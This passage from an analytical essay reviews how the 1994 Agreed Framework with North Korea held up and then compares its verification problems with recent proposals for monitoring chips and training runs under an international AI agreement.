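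Pollack thought the speed of North Korea's moves pointed to careful planning. He wrote that North Korea might have restarted the plutonium programme anyway, but that the oil cutoff made the restart much easier to justify.

### Who kept which promises

The US record under the agreement was mixed, although President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side. Aoki (2018), in *Will North Korea denuclearize after the Singapore Summit?*, found that the promised oil arrived, but often late, because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The Clinton administration lifted only minor sanctions in January 1995, although North Korea was then in full compliance, and broader relief did not come until June 2000. The first reactor, due in 2003, was unlikely to run before 2008. The promised assurances against nuclear attack were inconsistent. A joint statement in 2000 disclaimed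 "hostile intent", but in 2002 Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review named the country as a possible nuclear target.

North Korea claimed that the United States had delivered only the oil. But North Korea had caused some of the delay itself by blocking American plans for a liaison office in Pyongyang and resisting accepting South Korean reactors. In 1998 it fired a long-range missile over Japan. The deal did not forbid this, but the launch slowed the reactor project. North Korea did keep the plutonium plants frozen, and senior American officials acknowledged in 2001 that it was meeting its obligations.

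### Cheating, retaliation or insurance

The harshest explanation is that North Korea meant to cheat from the start. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) cites Pollack's later book *No Exit* as an example. Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, former American negotiators whom Lawrence interviewed, blamed the collapse on North Korean cheating alone. North Korea gave good reason for suspicion. It kept its spent fuel and its reprocessing plant, put off inspections of its past, and took the oil while it looked for a second route to a bomb. Its dealings with Khan began before Bush took office, so his hostility cannot explain them.

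The timing fits this explanation less well. According to Lawrence, the available intelligence suggests that the enrichment programme lay dormant until 1997, four years after North Korea first offered to trade away its reactors. If North Korea had been set on building bombs, it would have been giving up a nearly complete plutonium complex for a uranium programme that barely existed. It did not give up plutonium altogether, because it still had the stored rods, but it let two large reactors decay, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to build as many weapons as possible.

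Others argue that both sides broke their promises. Lawrence attributes this view to the political scientist David Kang, and an article published by the Arms Control Association describes North Korea as "playing tit-for-tat", cooperating when Washington did and retaliating when it did not. The order of events partly supports this view, because in 1995 the United States eased sanctions less than it had promised, before the known surge in North Korea's centrifuge purchases. North Korea also warned publicly in 2001 that delays to the reactors could end the deal.

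But retaliation can change the other side's behaviour only if that side knows about it, and North Korea hid the centrifuge programme. Insurance against the deal's failure better explains the secrecy. Aoki considers insurance the most benign interpretation and offers a harsher one, that North Korea would trade away its plutonium only as long as it could keep a uranium option. Aoki argues that the United States never fully carried out its own commitments, so nobody can tell whether North Korea would have kept to the deal if the United States had done so.

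### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Defenders of the deal argue that abandoning it was worse than tolerating its flaws. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons. Pollack wrote that the two governments had discarded an imperfect arrangement that had capped the weapons programme for nearly a decade.

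The size of the benefit depends heavily on the two larger, unfinished reactors. The estimates below cover the eight years to the end of 2002 and exclude the plutonium in the stored rods, because the freeze only delayed North Korea's use of it. For the small reactor, the low rate is about 3 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is the average for the fuel unloaded in 1994 if it had been in the core since 1986. The high rate is 6.6 kilograms a year, based on Albright's practical limit. The estimates assume that the two larger reactors would have started in January 2000, several years behind schedule. The weapon numbers assume that reprocessing loses a tenth of the plutonium and that each weapon needs 6 kilograms.

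| Reactors running without a freeze | Annual output assumed | Plutonium by the end of 2002 | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 3 to 6.6 kg for eight years | 25 to 53 kg | 4 to 8 |
| Small reactor and the 50-megawatt reactor | A further 40 to 53 kg for three years | 145 to 212 kg | 22 to 32 |
| All three | A further 275 kg from the two larger reactors for three years | 850 to 878 kg | About 130 |

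The figures for the small reactor are the most reliable, because it already worked. North Korea itself said it lacked much of the graphite for the two larger ones, so it might have finished neither by 2000. Hubbard's figure of 100 weapons would have required more than two years of output from both larger reactors. All the figures also depend on nobody stopping North Korea by force or sanctions, although the Clinton administration had planned an air attack on Yongbyon in 1994.

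The deal's effect on the two larger reactors continued after the deal collapsed. In 2010 a senior official at Yongbyon told Hecker that the reactors had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap". Lawrence estimates that North Korea lost more than 98 per cent of its emerging plutonium complex, which matches the two reactors' share of planned electrical capacity.

The freeze did nothing to stop the centrifuges, as critics can fairly point out, but neither did ending it. Ending it gave North Korea several weapons' worth of plutonium within months, whereas the CIA thought in November 2002 that the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating.

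### Reactors as a commitment

Lawrence argues that most accounts misunderstand what the light-water reactors were for. If North Korea had wanted only energy, it should have preferred fossil-fuel plants, which would have been cheaper, faster to build and easier to connect to its grid. Instead it insisted on reactors and risked the whole agreement over whether the United States would visibly lead the project.

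His explanation is a commitment problem, in which two sides cannot make a deal they would both like because one of them would later have reason to break it. The United States was negotiating because North Korea could make plutonium. Once North Korea had dismantled its plants, the United States could have dropped its promises with little consequence, so written promises gave North Korea little assurance. Reactors could change those incentives. Construction makes up about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear power, and the builders recover that money only if the reactor runs for decades. North Korea would have depended on foreign fuel and expertise, which suppliers could withhold if it returned to making weapons. The supply agreement therefore paired expensive stages of construction with irreversible steps towards disarmament.

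Lawrence thinks American politics undermined this arrangement. Members of Congress saw the reactors as a bribe. They barred American money for building them, and in effect capped the US contribution to KEDO at $30 million a year. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the project, so the spending gave North Korea little assurance about American intentions. On this view, the centrifuge purchases of the late 1990s were a hedge against American abandonment.

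Some of the negotiators support this account. Gallucci told Lawrence that the project would have left the United States "hardwired in", and in 2006 North Korea's foreign ministry called the reactors "a physical guarantee". But Reiss called them a "shiny new toy" for the regime, and Samore recalled that when pressed, North Korean officials said little more than that Kim Il Sung wanted them. Lawrence answers that both men began negotiating with North Korea after the choice of reactors was settled.

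His argument explains the choice of reactors better than the idea that they were simply a bribe. It is less well supported on North Korean motives, because he had no access to the government's internal records. A hidden enrichment plant would have broken North Korea's commitments whether it was meant as a hedge or as part of a plan to cheat, and Washington could not have determined which from purchase records.

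### Deciding how to respond

The United States detected the enrichment programme when, by its own estimate, the programme was still years from being able to produce a weapon. Washington still had to decide how to respond, and its policy changed within weeks while the intelligence stayed much the same. Secretary of State Colin Powell already knew of the findings when he met North Korea's foreign minister on 31 July 2002, and later said that "we wanted to move forward" anyway. On 7 August Pritchard, the American envoy, visited the reactor site as workers poured concrete. By October Washington treated the same findings as a reason to refuse negotiations. Pollack traces the change to late August, when Washington learned that Japan's prime minister was about to visit Pyongyang and feared losing control of policy towards the North.

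The Agreed Framework gave little guidance on the enrichment charge. Gallucci had told Congress in December 1994 that the United States would treat enrichment as a breach. But Aoki explains that American negotiators had kept the word out of the text, partly because they did not want commitments they could not verify. The ban on enrichment rested on North Korea's joint declaration with South Korea, and Washington and Pyongyang had never agreed how much equipment a country could buy before it "possessed" a plant. The Agreed Framework also contained no procedure for judging an alleged breach and no scale of penalties.

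Washington had alternatives to stopping the oil. It could have asked North Korea to account for the equipment it had bought, or involved the IAEA. Pollack found no evidence that it had tried either before Kelly's visit. A negotiated site visit, as at Kumchang-ri, would have been harder, because American officials had no confirmed location to inspect. On 25 October North Korea offered to address American security concerns in return for a non-aggression treaty, recognition of its sovereignty and no interference with its economy. The administration refused to bargain, arguing that talks would reward the violation, which was a reasonable worry after North Korea's demand for cash at Kumchang-ri.

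Some officials also wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the enrichment finding "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". Tong Kim doubted that American policy would have been different even if Kang had denied everything.

Aoki argues that stopping the oil made sense as a punishment, but not as a way to limit North Korea's supply of bomb material. It did not directly affect the centrifuges, and it removed a major reason for North Korea to keep its plutonium plants shut. The United States was then preparing for war in Iraq, and its officials expected bombing the reprocessing plant to provoke an attack on South Korea. When North Korea began to reprocess the stored rods in 2003, Washington had neither inspectors at Yongbyon nor a military option it was willing to use.

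## 2023–2026: how writers on AI governance use the case

### Who cites the agreement

Few writers on AI governance discuss the Agreed Framework by name. Most who draw on nuclear history use the IAEA's work in general or US–Soviet treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes the IAEA among its five case studies, but its example of non-compliance is Iran. Other writers mention North Korea but not the deal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites North Korea in a note as a country that left the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons.

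The clearest exception is Baker (2023), who writes in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the Agreed Framework "just involved agreement to CSAs with the IAEA". CSAs are comprehensive safeguards agreements, the ordinary kind, and North Korea already had one. North Korea promised to comply eventually with roughly these terms, but the inspections between 1994 and 2002 were narrower. Inspectors monitored five facilities and had no right to demand special inspections elsewhere. The freeze also went further than ordinary safeguards in one respect, because it shut the reactor down. The freeze years are therefore a poor test of how well ordinary safeguards work.

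Baker also thinks the deal probably slowed North Korea's weapons programme, because North Korea complied with it for years. The record supports this for plutonium. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy expert at Harvard, made the same point in The World's *The Iran nuclear deal has North Korea written all over it* (2015), though he accepted that North Korea had cheated.

Baker's most direct lesson from North Korea is that inspectors cannot do without intelligence tips about secret sites. He counts four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In North Korea, Iran and Syria, the leads came mainly from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. His conclusion is right about the suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, although the IAEA's own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration.

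Baker bases his advice on AI on the nuclear record as a whole. He found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, though few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI and expanding it when governments are willing, because each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. The Agreed Framework is an awkward case for this advice because it also began with narrow monitoring, but the fuller inspections meant to follow never took place. Baker does want the first system to include powers that would let inspectors close its gaps quickly, which the 1994 negotiators did not obtain.

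### Tracking chips and checking their work

Most of the proposals concern training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out new models on that scale. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also gives a limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the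 further training of an existing model. The agreement would cover any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips.

Under this plan, governments would find existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because chips come from a small number of suppliers. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

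MIRI's reply to the objection that states would cheat relies on overlapping sources of information and on harsh enforcement. Governments would combine supply-chain records with intelligence, power-use data, inspections and whistleblowers. MIRI's researchers expect some chips to escape detection, but think there could be too few for a serious secret project. They also expect governments that feared extinction to punish cheating, first with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting the project.

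Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which a country shows that permitted activities account for all its large-scale computing. In a scheme described by Scher and Thiergart, a data centre would record what its chips do, and inspectors would check the records, partly by repeating some of the work in a second data centre that both sides trust. The owner would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still send text answers to users, but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently.

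Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre for confidential calculations. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites, rapid improvements in algorithms and secret military work on the same chips. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Access explains much of the difference. Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of research, but argue that inspectors inside data centres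 can often substitute for those methods.

### What governments would accept

Intrusive inspections may be hard to negotiate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and discussed three in detail. It rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. It gave detailed hardware inventories a low feasibility rating, because they would need an international body with the power to demand them. Yet an inventory is the natural starting point for tracking chips, much as a list of nuclear material was for safeguards in North Korea.

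Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal scored 48.82, though the scores depend on how the provisions are weighted. They argue that the US–Soviet treaties scored high because both sides had similar reasons and abilities to demand inspections. Under the Agreed Framework, by contrast, inspectors checked only North Korean facilities. An AI agreement between the United States and China could make inspections reciprocal, which might make them easier to accept. Wan and colleagues also expect governments to accept reporting requirements for AI more readily than deep access to systems and data.

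Mark Daley, of Canada's Western University, worries about what else inspectors would learn while verifying an AI agreement. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers a US–China agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance. To check a run, monitors might need data on chip use, networks and the training work. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which data centres do national-security work. Better AI tools would help monitors find violations, but would also help them extract secrets. Fear of spying would lead governments to restrict access, and the resulting uncertainty would give opponents of the deal grounds to demand more access. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but thinks nobody has shown that they could do this against a determined state.

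He also argues that technology cannot settle how much verification is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) made a related point about the Agreed Framework, warning that absolutism about verification might be as dangerous to the United States as some North Korean violations.

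Ankit Panda, whose earlier work with Dalton dealt with verification in North Korea, turned to AI with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They complain that AI writers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, whereas arms control treaties let states check limits they have agreed with each other. The Agreed Framework combined the two, since IAEA inspectors monitored a bargain between two governments. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expect the same for AI. In an essay excerpted in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026), Panda and Christopher David LaRoche criticise AI leaders for starting with nuclear institutions and then trying to make the technology fit them.

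### The case against an agreement

Some writers use arms control history to argue against any AI treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count.

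That is a strong objection to rules on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training runs, which inspectors would check before the finished model existed. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on smuggling is more damaging to MIRI's plan. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. But Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls on chips and cloud access, which would require some of the same tracking to enforce.

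Their historical examples concern enforcement as much as detection. By their own account, other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act. In 2002 the United States had likewise detected North Korea's enrichment effort but had no agreed procedure for responding. Their view of the Soviet and Russian record is harsher than that of Baker, who found that the United States had mostly confirmed compliance with three major missile and warhead treaties. The main exception was a banned Russian missile, which the United States denounced about five years after Russia began developing it.

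R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes binding limits, and it cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage until Japan withdrew from the system in 1934 and built freely. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme despite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. R Street thinks AI would be harder to limit than navies because it has no equivalent of tonnage.

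FLOP is the obvious candidate, but its relation to a model's abilities changes as training methods improve. The Biological Weapons Convention, which Wan and colleagues gave only 18.82, is weaker evidence against inspections because it has no international inspection system. Japan's withdrawal is harder to answer, because inspectors can report that a country is leaving, as they did in North Korea, but cannot make it stay.

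### Frozen reactors and declared data centres

The four more detailed comparisons below between the Agreed Framework and chip controls are inferences from the nuclear record and go beyond what these writers argue, although Baker does draw the lesson about intelligence tips from the North Korean case.

If a country agreed to switch off some of its chips, inspectors could use seals and cameras to confirm that the chips stayed off, much as inspectors did with the plants at Yongbyon. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

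But most AI proposals would keep data centres running. Under MIRI's plan, companies could still use existing models to answer questions, on the same kinds of chips that could train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore need to know what a data centre was computing, whereas inspectors at Yongbyon mostly needed to know whether a plant was operating. Checking the computations would run into the secrecy problem Daley describes.

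Chips are also easier to move than reactors. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring of chips, power and cloud services as the first layer, with inspections in reserve. Its data on 33 treaties show that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

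Even good monitoring would leave the owner with working chips if the deal collapsed. North Korea reprocessed its stored fuel within months of expelling the inspectors. A country with a large monitored data centre might need less time, because it could start a forbidden run as soon as the inspectors left.

### Unexplained plutonium and missing chips

The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before the freeze. An AI agreement would raise a similar question about chips that countries had acquired before they joined. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give countries 120 days to find all clusters above the 16-chip limit and move them into declared facilities. Baker suggests instruments on chip-making machines and continuous checks of what leaves the factories, but these would detect only new production.

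Investigators might find past chip purchases easier to reconstruct than North Korea's plutonium production. A few companies make most advanced chips, so their sales records could be used to check a country's declaration, whereas the IAEA had to rely heavily on North Korea for operating records. But plutonium left traces that laboratories could date, and Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of such sampling. Inspectors who found a chip in a warehouse could learn little about what it had computed.

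A small error in the inventory could also matter a great deal, because a chip can go on computing day after day. Suppose a country has a million H100-class chips and inspectors account for 98 per cent of them. The missing 2 per cent is 20,000 chips. An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a standard precision. If each missing chip achieves about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, then over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) they perform

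20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 62 times the level at which MIRI would ban training. The chips would pass that level in about 35 hours. The same calculation for smaller numbers of chips gives:

| Unmonitored chips | Share of a million | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016% | 5 × 10²² | One-twentieth |
| 320 | 0.032% | 1 × 10²⁴ | About equal |
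| 20,000 | 2% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | About 62 times |

The 2 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate of how many chips would escape. The calculation also assumes that someone could secretly house, power and connect them, or spread them over many sites without losing much efficiency. Passing the threshold would break the agreement but would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

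Still, an inventory alone could not enforce this limit unless it was accurate to within a few hundred chips in a million. Inspectors would need other evidence of a large hidden cluster, such as its power use or a tip from someone who worked there. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would permit much larger training runs. The same 20,000 chips would need nearly five months to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give investigators more time.

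### Enrichment and progress outside the limit

The negotiators of the Iran deal tried to avoid the gap that uranium enrichment had exposed in the freeze. In a 2015 comparison of the two deals, the Carnegie Endowment stressed that the proposed agreement with Iran addressed every pathway to a weapon. Baker points out that the deal also included a new kind of monitoring that required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. Such monitoring would have been relevant to North Korea, where purchases were the main evidence of enrichment.

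A limit on training runs could leave similar gaps. Better algorithms might let a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run, by computing more when they answer a question, so he treats training compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability. To try to close these gaps, MIRI would limit post-training and restrict research into more efficient methods, and would check the research rules partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

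The comparison with enrichment is imperfect, because inspectors can find a centrifuge plant, but a better training method might be only a few pages of code. Its inventor might have broken no rule, whereas North Korea had promised not to possess an enrichment plant. More inspections would not solve that problem, but lower thresholds might. The draft treaty would let the head of its inspectorate change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the approval of its governing council. The Agreed Framework had no comparable way to extend its restrictions to new routes.

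### Kumchang-ri and a suspected data centre

An AI agreement could establish in advance the right of entry that inspectors lacked at Kumchang-ri, but it would matter who approves inspections. The current version of MIRI's proposal requires unanimous consent for challenge inspections from an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft treaty linked to the book would let a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection, so no single country could veto it.

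Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that countries have avoided calling for challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would reduce that problem, but they would not work at a site that reported no data. The suspicion about Kumchang-ri came from outside intelligence, and suspicion about a secret data centre probably would too.

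An inspection of a data centre might also be less conclusive than the one at Kumchang-ri. Bare rock there was good evidence that there had been no reactor, but someone hiding a data centre could remove the chips during a delay of several months and leave behind an ordinary industrial building with a large power supply. If the chips were still there, inspectors would have found an undeclared cluster, but they might not be able to tell what it had trained. The owner could also have already copied the finished model elsewhere. Daley argues that monitoring provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only once the model could have been copied. He therefore proposes that inspectors check training while it is under way and have a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run.
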